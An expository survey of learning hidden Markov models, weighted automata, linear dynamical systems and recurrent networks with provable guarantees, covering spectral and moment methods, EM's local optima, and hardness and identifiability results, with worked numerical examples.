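# Learning recurrent sequence models with provable guarantees: spectral methods and the method of moments

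## What is being learned, and what a guarantee promises

A recurrent sequence model reads or produces a sequence one step at a time, and carries from each step to the next a hidden state that holds the past information relevant to the future. Speech recognition, genomics, control engineering and econometrics all use such models, and recurrent neural networks are one type. Learning a model means estimating its parameters, or at least its predictions, from observed sequences.

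These models are hard to learn because the data don't include the hidden state, which helps produce every observation. If they did, counting or linear regression would be enough to learn most of these models. The usual training methods instead start from a guess and improve it in small steps, and this local search can stop at a poor answer.

The method of moments avoids the guess by measuring a few averages in the data and solving for a model that reproduces them. It is called a spectral method when its central step is a singular value or eigenvalue decomposition. *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2008) proved that such a method succeeds on a large class of models. Some restriction on the class is unavoidable, because the unrestricted problem is hard under standard cryptographic assumptions.

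### The models

In a hidden Markov model (HMM), an unseen state $h_t$ moves at random among $m$ values and emits one of $n$ visible symbols $x_t$ at each step. A transition matrix $T$, an observation matrix $O$ and an initial distribution $\pi$ determine everything:

$$T_{ij} = \Pr[h_{t+1}=i \mid h_t=j], \quad O_{ij} = \Pr[x_t=i \mid h_t=j], \quad \pi_i = \Pr[h_1=i].$$

The columns of $T$ and $O$ each sum to 1. For example, suppose a machine is either working or broken, and stays in the same state from one step to the next with probability 0.9. It emits the symbol *a* with probability 0.8 when working and 0.2 when broken, and otherwise emits *b*. It is equally likely to start in either state. An observer sees only the string of *a*'s and *b*'s.

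The probability of any string is a product of matrices. For each symbol $x$, let $A_x = T\,\mathrm{diag}(O_{x,1},\dots,O_{x,m})$, which weights each state by its chance of emitting $x$ and then moves the state forward. Then

$$\Pr[x_1,\dots,x_t] = \mathbf{1}^\top A_{x_t}\cdots A_{x_1}\pi,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. For the machine, $A_a\pi = (0.37, 0.13)$, whose entries sum to 0.5, the probability of *a*. Multiplying by $A_a$ once more gives $(0.269, 0.053)$, so the string *aa* has probability 0.322. Dividing $(0.37, 0.13)$ by its sum gives $(0.74, 0.26)$, the observer's belief about the next state after one *a*. Repeating this multiply-and-rescale step is the forward algorithm. No predictor can do better when the parameters are known, and *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses it as the benchmark for other predictors for that reason.

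A weighted automaton keeps the matrix product and drops the requirement that the numbers be probabilities. It computes a function on strings,

$$f(x_1\cdots x_k) = \alpha^\top A_{x_1}\cdots A_{x_k}\beta,$$

with a start vector $\alpha$, an end vector $\beta$ and one matrix per symbol. Balle and Mohri, in *Learning Weighted Automata*, describe the same value as a sum over paths through the automaton, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Two states are enough to count the *a*'s in a string: take $\alpha=(1,0)$, $\beta=(0,1)$, $A_a=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, and the identity matrix for every other symbol.

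A linear dynamical system has a hidden vector of real numbers in place of a discrete state. With input $u_t$ and output $y_t$,

$$h_{t+1} = Ah_t + Bu_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = Ch_t + Du_t + z_t,$$

where $w_t$ and $z_t$ are noise. Bakshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A New Approach to Learning Linear Dynamical Systems*, give the example of tracking an object by radar: the state is its position, velocity and acceleration, and Newton's laws supply $A$.

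Recurrent neural networks usually put a nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation, around the update. A first-order network adds the input to the previous state, $h_t = \sigma(Ux_t + Vh_{t-1})$. A network that reads text one character at a time and predicts the next character often has this form. A second-order network multiplies the two:

$$[h_t]_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j,k} \mathcal{A}_{ijk}\,[h_{t-1}]_j\,[x_t]_k\Big).$$

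It is linear when $\sigma$ is absent. The one-unit network $h_t = x_t h_{t-1}$ can compound a sequence of growth rates, which no linear first-order network can do.

These classes overlap. Every HMM is a weighted automaton with $\alpha=\pi$, $\beta=\mathbf{1}$ and the HMM's matrices transposed. The converse is false, since the counting automaton returns values above 1. When the inputs are symbols, weighted automata and linear second-order networks are the same class. If each symbol is encoded as a one-hot vector, the sum over $k$ selects the matrix for that symbol, and the number of states does not change. The network is more general only because it also accepts real-valued vectors. A linear first-order network is a linear dynamical system without noise, and a second-order network can simulate a first-order one if the input and the state each have a constant entry.

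HMMs and linear dynamical systems are less closely related. The randomness in an HMM's output depends on the state, whereas the noise in a linear dynamical system is independent of it. Hsu and colleagues say this is why the older spectral algorithms from control theory did not apply directly to HMMs.

Nonlinear networks lie outside all the linear classes, but linear systems can approximate some nonlinear ones. Dogariu, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2025), in *Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics*, divide the state space of a bounded nonlinear system into small cells and treat movement between cells as a Markov chain. This gives a linear system that approximates the original but has a very large dimension. The construction requires that the dynamics never push two nearby states further apart.

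### How people usually train them

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. When the states are observed, the log-likelihood splits into separate terms, and the maximum likelihood estimates for an HMM are simple frequencies. When the states are hidden, the likelihood of a string of length $t$ is a sum over $m^t$ possible state paths, so its logarithm no longer splits and can have many local maxima. Yang, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2015), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for the Baum-Welch Algorithm*, point out that the global maximum is a good estimate under mild conditions but is not straightforward to find. Similarly, least squares finds the maximum for a linear dynamical system if the state is observed, but the problem becomes non-convex if it is hidden.

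Expectation-maximisation (EM) searches for parameters that maximise the likelihood by alternating two steps. The E-step uses the current parameters to compute the probability of each hidden state at each time step. The M-step treats those probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates the parameters from them. For HMMs, EM is called the Baum–Welch algorithm. A round of EM never lowers the likelihood, but EM can stop at a stationary point that is not the global maximum.

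Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, showed how bad that point can be. They studied mixtures, in which each observation comes independently from one of several bell-shaped clusters. In one example, three clusters lie on a line, two close together and one far away, and EM has put one centre midway between the close pair and two centres on the distant cluster. A local maximum lies near this arrangement, and its likelihood can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. More data do not help, because the proof already assumes infinitely many samples. For suitably placed mixtures of $m$ clusters, EM started from randomly chosen data points fails with probability at least $1-e^{-cm}$ for some constant $c$. Textbooks such as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) advise running EM from several starting points and keeping the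 best result, but on these mixtures the number of restarts would have to grow exponentially with $m$.

The bad cases for mixtures also exist among HMMs, because a mixture is an HMM whose next state does not depend on the present one, but these HMMs have no memory. For HMMs with memory, Yang and colleagues proved that Baum–Welch converges quickly to the neighbourhood of the truth if it starts close enough, and they worked out the details for two states with Gaussian outputs. Later work on mixtures is more encouraging. In *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that a gradient version of EM reaches the truth from a random start when the $m$ true clusters are well separated and the fitted model has on the order of $m\log m$ clusters. This result assumes independent draws, so it does not cover sequences.

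Backpropagation through time is the standard way to train recurrent networks. It unrolls the network into one long chain with a copy of the same weights at every step, runs the chain forward, and then passes sensitivities backward. If $\ell_t$ is the loss at step $t$ and $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h_{t+1}$ with respect to $h_t$, the recursion is

$$p_t = \nabla_h \ell_t(h_t) + J_t^\top p_{t+1},$$

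starting from zero after the last step. Here $p_t$ measures how a small change in $h_t$ affects the present loss and all later ones. Adding up the contributions of the shared weights over all steps gives the gradient, and training moves the weights a little way downhill. Schiller and Müller (2026), in *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property*, write this for a general state-space model that covers ordinary recurrent networks, gated ones such as LSTMs, and newer designs such as Mamba.

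Unrolling the recursion multiplies many matrices $J_t$ together, so the gradient may shrink toward zero or grow very large over long spans, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains. Pascanu (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed rescaling the gradient whenever it grows too large, and this is now routine. A separate problem is that even an exact gradient gives only the downhill direction from the current weights, so descent can end in a local minimum that is not the global minimum.

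It is less clear how often poor local minima are the actual problem. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) lists local optima as an obstacle, but also reports that in large neural networks they are far outnumbered by saddle points, which descent can escape. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) finds that training gets trapped on high-loss plateaus in two-layer networks that are not recurrent, and that having more units than the network needs partly reduces the problem.

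### Solving instead of searching

A moment is an average of products of observed quantities, such as the mean or the average of the squares. The method of moments estimates unknown parameters by writing each moment as a formula in those parameters, setting that formula equal to the moment's measured value, and solving for the parameters. Karl Pearson used it in 1894 to separate a mixture of two bell curves.

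A simple version fits on a few lines. Suppose half the data come from a bell curve centred at $\mu_1$, half from one centred at $\mu_2$, and both have variance 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[x] = \frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[x^2] = 1 + \frac{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2}{2}.$$

Suppose the measured averages are 0 and 17. The centres then sum to 0 and their squares sum to 32, so their product is $-16$. The centres are therefore the roots of $z^2-16=0$, which are $-4$ and $4$. This calculation needs no starting guess and has no local optimum to get stuck in.

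The method is less reliable when the centres are closer together. With 10,000 samples from the mixture at $\pm4$, the typical error in the average square is about 0.08, which shifts the estimated centres by only 0.01. With centres at $\pm0.1$, the true average square is 1.01, compared with 1 for a single cluster. The typical error with 10,000 samples is about 0.014, so the measured average square may well fall below 1, in which case the equations have no real solution.

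Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade (2012), in *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models*, note that the classical method of moments is difficult to use for larger models because it needs moments of about as high an order as there are parameters, and averages of high powers are very noisy. They instead use several observations of the same hidden state. In an HMM, the past, present and future symbols are three noisy views of the present state, so the frequencies of pairs and triples of symbols can replace the high-order moments. The number of samples they need grows polynomially with the number of hidden states, whereas earlier moment methods for mixtures generally needed exponentially many.

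### Rank, singular values and the pseudoinverse

Pair frequencies form a matrix, and the algorithms depend on a few facts about matrices. For the machine above, the probabilities of two successive symbols are

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0.322 & 0.178\\ 0.178 & 0.322\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. Here it is 2, equal to the number of hidden states. If the machine instead emitted *a* and *b* with equal probability in both conditions, all four entries would be 0.25 and the rank would drop to 1, because the symbols would carry no information about the state. Hsu and colleagues exclude such cases with a rank condition, which requires $T$ and $O$ to have rank $m$ and every entry of $\pi$ to be positive. No state's output distribution can then be a mixture of the others'.

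A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of a column and a row of unit length, multiplied by a non-negative number called a singular value. With $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$,

$$P = 0.5\,uu^\top + 0.144\,vv^\top.$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. Inverting $P$ replaces each singular value by its reciprocal, which gives $2\,uu^\top + 6.94\,vv^\top$. The matrix of 0.25s has no inverse, because its second singular value is zero. Its pseudoinverse inverts the non-zero value and keeps the zero as zero, which gives $2\,uu^\top$, a matrix of ones. The pseudoinverse also exists for matrices that are not square.

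Most sample bounds in this field contain the inverse of a smallest singular value, because inverting a small value magnifies sampling error. If the machine in the example instead emits *a* with probability 0.55 when in order and 0.45 when out of order, the rank is still 2, but the smaller singular value of $P$ falls from 0.144 to 0.004 and its reciprocal rises to 250. A sampling error of 0.001 in either direction can then put the reciprocal anywhere between 200 and 333, and reducing the typical error to 0.001 takes about 250,000 independent pairs. With the original machine, the same error changes the reciprocal by less than one per cent.

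### What a theorem can promise

Consistency means that the estimate converges to the truth as the data grow without limit, but it does not specify how much data is enough. A finite-sample bound gives a sample complexity, which is a number of examples sufficient for error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. A useful theorem also bounds the running time. Bakshi and colleagues, for instance, prove that the matrices of a linear dynamical system can be estimated to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least 9/10, from a trajectory of polynomial length and in polynomial time.

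Theorems also differ in what they guarantee an algorithm will recover. Some guarantee the true parameters, as far as the data determine them. The labels of an HMM's states are arbitrary, so its parameters can be recovered only up to relabelling. Those of a linear dynamical system can be recovered only up to an invertible change of basis in the hidden vector, which leaves the outputs unchanged.

Other theorems guarantee only accurate predictions. In improper learning, the algorithm returns a predictor that need not have the form or the parameters of the true model. Hsu and colleagues call their algorithm improper because it does not output $T$ and $O$, but its internal state is still a linear transformation of the true belief about the hidden state. The algorithm of Dogariu and colleagues departs further from the true model, predicting the next observation from filtered versions of past ones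 without estimating a hidden state. The guarantee compares its errors with those of the best predictor in a class of large linear systems.

Recovering a model's parameters is harder than predicting well, sometimes much harder. *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this gap for HMMs with Gaussian outputs of known covariance. An error in the fitted distribution of observations can grow by a factor of order $\Delta^{-(2s-2)}$ when it carries over to the output centres, where $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between centres and $s$ is the size of the largest group of neighbouring centres. At $\Delta = 0.1$, this factor is of order a hundred for four centres in two well-separated pairs ($\Delta^{-2}$) and a million for four in a single clump ($\Delta^{-6}$).

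If the fitted model has too many states, the error bound for the centres shrinks more slowly, with the fourth root of the number of sequences instead of the square root, and the data may not determine the individual transition probabilities of the surplus states. All of these rates assume that the global maximum of the likelihood has been found, but the theorem gives no algorithm for finding it.

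Guarantees also differ in what they assume about where the data come from. In the realisable setting, some model in the assumed class produced the data. In the agnostic setting, the class is only an approximation, and the aim is to do nearly as well as its best member. Most guarantees for moment methods assume the realisable setting. Dogariu and colleagues also prove their main results in that setting, though for a broad class of nonlinear systems, and they expect the argument to extend to the agnostic setting. Jin and colleagues consider it an advantage of maximum likelihood that it tolerates small departures from the assumed model.

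### How the learner gets its data

The error analysis is easiest when the sequences are independent. Hsu and colleagues assume many independent sequences that all start from the same initial distribution, and their proof uses only the first three symbols of each. They note that in practice one would use every symbol.

Often the only data is one long sequence, whose neighbouring triples are not independent. If the influence of past hidden states fades quickly, this dependence only reduces the effective sample size. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) adapts the proof of Hsu and colleagues to this case, assuming that the chain starts in its long-run distribution. If the influence does not fade, plain averaging can fail altogether. For linear dynamical systems like those used in radar tracking, Bakshi and colleagues show that the variance of the obvious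 moment estimate grows with time, so the estimate can stay inaccurate however long the trajectory. Their algorithm first transforms the observations to keep the variance bounded. *Learning clusters of partially observed linear dynamical systems* (2025) quantifies the trade-off between one long sequence and many short ones, showing that pooling $N$ trajectories from similar systems cuts the estimation error by a factor of $\sqrt N$.

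Labelled words are strings paired with their values under the target function, such as a score for each sentence. The strings need not come from the model. According to Balle and Mohri, a spectral method can learn a weighted automaton from strings drawn from an unrelated distribution if it first fills in the missing entries of a partly observed table of values.

Queries let the learner choose its own examples. A membership query asks for the value of a chosen string. An equivalence query submits a complete hypothesis and returns either confirmation or a string on which the hypothesis is wrong. Learning finite automata from given examples alone is intractable under cryptographic assumptions, but with both kinds of query it takes time polynomial in the size of the automaton and the length of the longest counterexample. Balle and Mohri describe how this result was extended to weighted automata.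 A trained language model supports something close to membership queries, since it assigns a probability to any continuation of any prompt, but it provides no way to confirm that a hypothesis about it is correct on every string.

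## Checking whether an efficient guarantee is possible

Most of the evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn every HMM or every finite automaton without queries is conditional. It shows that a fast learner would also solve problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. Noisy parity is the simplest of these problems to connect with sequence models, because a small HMM can generate its data.

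### A small HMM that is hard to learn

Suppose an HMM emits $d$ fair random bits and then a label. The label is the parity of $k$ of those bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise), flipped with probability $\eta$. The hidden state has to hold the current position, the parity of the relevant bits so far and, at a relevant position, the bit to emit. Four states per position are enough, so the model has at most $4d+2$ states. The learner receives many such strings but is not told which $k$ positions are relevant.

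With three relevant bits and $\eta=0.1$, each combination of the three bits and the label has probability $0.9/8=0.1125$ if the label matches the parity, and $0.1/8=0.0125$ if it does not. Dropping one of the three bits from the table leaves eight cells, each the sum of one matching and one non-matching case, so each has probability $0.125$. Adding irrelevant bits to the table does not help, because the missing bit is still a fair coin that decides the parity. The frequencies of single bits, pairs and triples are therefore the same for every choice of the three relevant positions. The first informative moment has order four, and with $k$ relevant bits it has order $k+1$.

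When only three bits are relevant, the problem is tractable because a learner can try every triple and keep the one whose parity best matches the labels. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-Noise (extended Abstract)* calls this simple enumeration. With $d=100$ there are only 161,700 triples, but there are about $10^{29}$ subsets of 50 bits, so the obstacle is computing time. The data are informative enough, because a wrong subset matches the label half the time and the right one 90% of the time. By a standard tail bound, 1,000 strings are almost certain to single out the right subset among all $2^{100}$.

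Without noise, each string would give a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination would find the relevant bits from little more than $d$ strings. With noise, adding equations also adds their errors. At $\eta=0.1$, the sum of $t$ labels has correlation $0.8^t$ with the true sum, which is about 0.11 for ten labels and $2\times10^{-10}$ for a hundred. The best-known algorithm, published in 2003, therefore adds as few equations as possible. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) describes how it sorts examples that agree on a block of bits into the same bucket, adds pairs within each bucket to cancel that block, and repeats this with further blocks until one unknown is left. Each final sum uses only about $\sqrt d$ examples, but filling the buckets takes $2^{O(d/\log d)}$ examples. A later variant needs only slightly more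 than $d$ examples but takes $2^{O(d/\log\log d)}$ time. Kothari and colleagues report that nobody has improved on either running time in over 20 years.

An HMM learner that returned accurate string probabilities could predict the label from the bits before it, and so would solve noisy parity. This argument uses only the learner's predictions, so it also applies to improper learning. Cheng (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word*, credits Mossel and Roch (2006) with the proof that learning general HMMs is at least as hard as noisy parity. The hardness of noisy parity is an unproved assumption, but *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) derives hardness at low noise rates from the assumed worst-case difficulty of two older problems about error-correcting codes.

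### What the hardness theorems assume

Other hardness theorems rest on different assumptions, and some apply only to learners that must return a particular kind of model. The oldest of these theorems are about deterministic finite automata (DFAs). A DFA reads a string one symbol at a time, moves to a state determined by its current state and that symbol, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. In 1978 Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton consistent with given accepted and rejected strings is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Gold's proof was for Mealy machines, which produce an output at every step, and *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* gives a new proof for DFAs with a two-letter alphabet. Pitt and Warmuth (1993) proved in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial*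 that if the smallest consistent automaton has $s$ states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding one with fewer than $s^c$ states, for any constant $c$, unless P = NP.

These results rule out efficiently finding a small automaton, but not improper learning, where the learner can output any kind of predictor. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) proved that an algorithm that efficiently predicts the labels of every finite automaton under every distribution of strings could be used to solve cryptographic problems such as inverting RSA encryption. Improper learning is therefore also intractable if those problems are hard.

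For models that generate strings, the classic result is from Abe and Warmuth (1992), in *On the Computational Complexity of Approximating Distributions by Probabilistic Automata*. Their probabilistic automata are closely related to HMMs and emit a symbol on each transition. The strings may come from any distribution, and the learner must return an automaton with a given number of states that is nearly as close to that distribution as the best one of that size. Abe and Warmuth showed that this takes a moderate amount of data, linear in the number of transition probabilities apart from logarithmic factors. But the computation is hard even with two states, since no algorithm runs in time polynomial in the alphabet size unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

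Their proof shows that even a single string is hard to fit. For a string of length $\ell$, a one-state automaton comes within a factor $2^\ell$ of the best two-state likelihood, but guaranteeing a factor $2^{\ell^{1-\alpha}}$, for any constant $\alpha>0$, is NP-hard. This does not rule out learning a two-state HMM from its own output, because the theorem allows arbitrary source distributions and requires a two-state answer. Terwijn (2002) removed the first limitation for HMMs in general, showing that efficient learning from an HMM's own output would contradict the cryptographic assumptions behind the hardness of learning finite automata.

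The newest results use lattice problems, which underlie much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. In the learning with errors (LWE) problem, an algorithm must distinguish noisy linear equations that share a secret solution from random equations. LWE resembles noisy parity, but with arithmetic modulo a larger number. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, assumes that LWE in dimension $r$ takes more than $2^{O(r^\beta)}$ time for some fixed $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm, proper or improper, can learn polynomial-size decision trees or DNFs (logical formulas that are true when every condition in at least one of several lists holds) under every input distribution.

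Vardi's proof shows how a learner could be used to break public-key encryption. Anyone with the public key can encrypt random bits and so produce as many labelled examples as the learner needs. A good predictor learned from these examples would then decrypt new messages. Ordinary decryption depends on too many input bits to be a small decision tree, so Vardi expands each encrypted message into tables of the values it could contribute under every possible piece of the secret key. Decryption then has to look up only one entry per table.

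Vardi notes that DFAs are hard to learn because DNFs are. If the input is repeated once for each of the DNF's lists of conditions, a DFA can check one list on each copy while tracking only its position, whether the current list still holds and whether an earlier one succeeded. In August 2026 a proposed quantum algorithm briefly cast doubt on lattice assumptions, but fprox (2026) reports in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* that critical errors make the algorithm non-functional. Vardi leaves open whether decision trees remain hard to learn when the inputs are uniformly random.

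### Bounds that need no conjecture

One can also prove limits without any cryptographic assumption, but only for a restricted class of algorithms, those that learn through statistical queries. In a statistical query, the learner asks for the average, over random examples, of a chosen function with values between $-1$ and 1. An oracle returns that average with an error of up to a tolerance $\tau$, and the learner never sees individual examples. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2025) defines hardness in this model to mean that a learner needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial.

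Most moment methods belong to this class. They estimate a list of averages, and their proofs show that the algebra tolerates a small error in each. With $N$ samples, the error in a bounded average is about $1/\sqrt N$, so statistical-query answers with tolerance $1/\sqrt N$ would work as well as the data. A statistical-query bound therefore limits the method, whatever linear algebra it applies to the averages.

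For parities the bound takes a few lines. Write labels as $\pm1$, and let $\chi_S(x)=\pm1$ be the parity of the bits in a subset $S$. The answer to a query depends on $S$ only through a correlation $c_S=\mathbb{E}[h(x)\chi_S(x)]$, where $h$ takes values between $-1$ and 1. Different parities are uncorrelated, which implies

$$\sum_S c_S^2 \le \mathbb{E}[h(x)^2] \le 1.$$

At most $1/\tau^2$ subsets can therefore have a correlation larger than $\tau$, and the oracle may give the same answer for all the others. With $d=100$ and $\tau=0.001$, roughly the accuracy of a million samples, one query rules out at most a million of about $10^{30}$ subsets, so the learner needs about $10^{24}$ queries. Label noise only makes the correlations smaller. Gaussian elimination on noiseless data is not subject to this bound because it combines individual examples instead of using averages.

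A DFA with $2d+1$ states can compute a parity of $d$ bits, so DFAs are hard for statistical queries even on uniformly random strings. Giapitzakis and colleagues proved that hardness can also arise without a parity in semiautomata, which are DFAs without a designated start state or accepting states. The learner receives the starting state, the input and the final state, which is more information than a single accept-or-reject bit.

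Their construction assigns each letter of the alphabet a pair of the $m$ states, and a coin toss decides whether a given semiautomaton swaps that pair or ignores the letter. After $\ell$ random letters, any two members of a family of $m!$ such semiautomata end in the same state with probability within $(1-\frac{1}{2m})^\ell$ of $1/m$, the chance level. With ten states, 295 letters bring the difference below $1/10!$, or about one in 3.6 million. The members are then nearly uncorrelated, as parities are, so a query can rule out only a few of them. The construction needs an alphabet of order $m^3\log m$ letters, so it does not cover small alphabets.

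### Excluding the hard cases

The hardness proofs use specially built models, which a theorem can exclude by assumption. The rank condition that Hsu and colleagues impose rules out the parity HMM, because $O$ has rank at most 2 when there are two symbols, while the number of states grows with $d$. A separation condition also rules it out. This condition requires the output distributions of different states to overlap so little that each observation nearly determines its state, but in the parity HMM, states that differ only in their running parity emit the same symbols until the label arrives.

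Probabilistic deterministic automata need a different condition. Such an automaton emits a random symbol at each step, and the symbol and the current state determine the next state, so anyone who knows the automaton can follow its state exactly. This property is not enough for efficient learning, because a source of noisy parities can have it too. In such a source, the running parity and the emitted bit determine the next running parity.

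In 2004 Clark and Thollard added the assumption that the states are distinguishable, meaning that for any two states, the probability of some continuation differs by at least $\mu$. Their learner builds the automaton outward from the start state. For each known state and each symbol, it collects the continuations that follow and compares their frequencies with those of the states found so far. If the frequencies are close to those of a known state, the learner treats the symbol as leading to that state. Otherwise it adds a new state. Cheng notes that the bounds depend on the distinguishability of the states and the expected length of the strings. Palmer and Goldberg (2007) later removed the dependence on string length by measuring error in total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event.

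When two states of the parity source have opposite running parity and $r$ bits left to emit, the first gives any particular continuation probability $0.9\times2^{-r}$ and the second gives it $0.1\times2^{-r}$, or the reverse, so $\mu$ is at most $0.8\times2^{-r}$. A bound polynomial in $1/\mu$ is then exponential in $r$, which is consistent with the hardness of noisy parity. Defining distinguishability by total variation distance and assuming it is large would not exclude this hard case, because the total variation distance between the two states is 0.8 for every $r$.

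### Assuming a typical automaton

A theorem can also guarantee success on almost all automata without excluding any in advance. Cheng considers a DFA with $m$ states and two letters, whose $2m$ transitions are independent and uniformly random. The learner receives uniformly random words of a fixed length, each labeled accept or reject, and never sees a state. For every fixed $\beta>0$, Cheng gives a polynomial-time algorithm that accurately predicts the labels of new words, except on a set of transition tables of probability $o(m^{-\beta})$. On the remaining tables, it succeeds for every start state and every choice of accepting states.

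Randomness in both the DFA and the words matters. According to Giapitzakis and colleagues, Angluin and others proved in 2010 that even random DFAs are hard to learn with statistical queries when an adversary chooses the distribution of words. They found a parity function embedded in the random DFA and chose words that expose it. They left the case of uniformly distributed words open.

Cheng's algorithm needs to compare two continuations from the same hidden state. Let $g(z)=\pm1$ be the label after one continuation from state $z$, and $h(z)$ the label after another. If $\omega_z$ is the long-run probability of state $z$, the learner needs $\sum_z\omega_z\,g(z)h(z)$. The data never contain both labels, because each word follows only one continuation from the state it has reached.

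The learner can estimate something close. It fixes a short history $w$ and averages the labels of all words that end in $w$ followed by the first continuation. Many random letters precede $w$, so the automaton is in a state drawn approximately from $\omega$ when it starts reading $w$. The learner does the same for the second continuation and multiplies the two averages. The product corresponds to two runs of the automaton from independent starting states. Both runs read $w$, then one reads the first continuation and the other reads the second. Averaging the products over all histories of length $\ell$ gives $J_\ell$.

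Some of these pairs have merged by the end of the history: the two copies have reached the same state, and since they read the same letters they stay together. Merged pairs contribute the same-state products that the learner wants. The pairs that are still apart contribute an unwanted term, and subtraction removes it. One more letter merges a fraction of about $1/m$ of the remaining pairs and hardly changes how the others are distributed over states. If $x$ is the fraction that stays apart, then

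$$\frac{J_{\ell+1}-x\,J_\ell}{1-x}\;\approx\;\sum_z \omega_z\,g(z)h(z).$$

For example, suppose that merged pairs have an average product of 0.3 and separate pairs an average of $-0.2$. If 90% of pairs are separate at one length and 81% at the next, then $x=0.9$, $J_\ell=-0.15$ and $J_{\ell+1}=-0.105$. The numerator is $-0.105+0.135=0.03$, and dividing by 0.1 gives 0.3, the value for a single state.

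The learner must also estimate $x$, because it cannot observe whether two copies have merged. It sets both continuations to the empty word, so that $g$ and $h$ are just the label of the current state. A merged pair then has a product of 1, so only separate pairs contribute to $1-J_\ell$. The ratio $(1-J_{\ell+1})/(1-J_\ell)$ estimates $x$.

Dividing by $1-x\approx1/m$ magnifies errors in the two averages by about $m$ and errors in $x$ by up to $m^2$, but both factors are polynomial. With enough of these products, the learner finds which combinations of future labels occur and treats each combination as a state. It determines which state a letter leads to by comparing the labels after that letter with those of the other states. The learner then predicts by following exact transitions, so errors do not accumulate along a word.

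With probability of order $1/m$, the table has a state that loops back to itself on both letters, so a word that enters it never leaves. To handle such rare tables and keep the failure probability below $m^{-\beta}$ for large $\beta$, the algorithm tries every possible set of transitions within small closed groups of states. This is one reason the degree of the polynomial depends on $\beta$.

The proven sample size is enormous. In a baseline version, with words of length $m$ and randomly chosen accepting states, the first batch of data alone has order $m^{573{,}722}$ words, up to logarithmic factors. For ten states that is a 1 followed by 573,722 zeros. Almost all of the exponent comes from long histories, because a given ending of $L$ letters occurs in only one word in $2^L$ and the proof uses $L\approx573{,}480\log_2 m$. By Cheng's formulas, the method applies only when words have at least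 about 18 million letters. For shorter words, this version records the label of every possible word.

Much shorter histories seem to work. Cheng computed the exact error of the subtraction for random automata with 64 states and found a median of 0.73 at history length 10, 0.02 at length 20 and 0.000016 at length 40. In another test, on 61 automata with 6 to 16 states, a simplified decoder given exact averages recovered 58 of them from histories of length 20. In the other three, some pairs of states never merge. These tests involve no sampling error, and any given 20-letter ending occurs in only one word in a million. Cheng leaves open whether a proof can use such short histories.

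### Whether the data determine the model

A model is identifiable if no other allowed model produces the same distribution of observations, apart from trivial changes such as relabelling the states. Identifiability is separate from efficiency. In noisy parity, the data determine the relevant bits, but no known algorithm finds them quickly. For the machine that emits *a* and *b* equally often in both conditions, the output probabilities are trivial to predict, but no amount of data is enough to estimate how often it breaks.

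In *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, Zubia and Jansen (2026) examine how hard it is to decide whether a given HMM is identifiable. Given a fully specified HMM and a family of permitted alternatives, the problem is to decide whether the family contains a different HMM with the same string probabilities.

Checking one proposed rival is easy. If two HMMs with $m$ and $m'$ states assign different probabilities to any string, they do so for some string of at most $m+m'-1$ symbols. There are exponentially many such strings, but the vectors that the forward algorithm produces for them lie in a space of dimension $m+m'$, so it is enough to check a basis of their span. The hard part is searching a continuous family for a rival that passes the check.

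Zubia and Jansen prove that this search can encode arbitrary polynomial equations. One of their examples starts from $xy=1/4$ and $x+y=1$, and adds a variable $z$ that must equal 0 or 1. At $z=0$ the extended system has only the solution $x=y=0$, which defines the given model. At $z=1$ it reduces to the original equations. They build a probabilistic automaton whose string probabilities enforce the extended system, so a rival exists exactly when the original equations have a solution. In this example the solution is $x=y=1/2$. They then convert the automaton into an HMM.

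Deciding identifiability is therefore as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has no real solution. This holds for families in which every entry of $\pi$, $T$ and $O$ is a constant, a parameter or one minus a parameter, and several entries may share a parameter. If each free entry has its own parameter and the rest are fixed, the problem is still coNP-hard, which makes it at least as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true. Both results hold with only two symbols, even if relabelled models count as the same model. An algorithm can decide every version considered using a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly exponential time.

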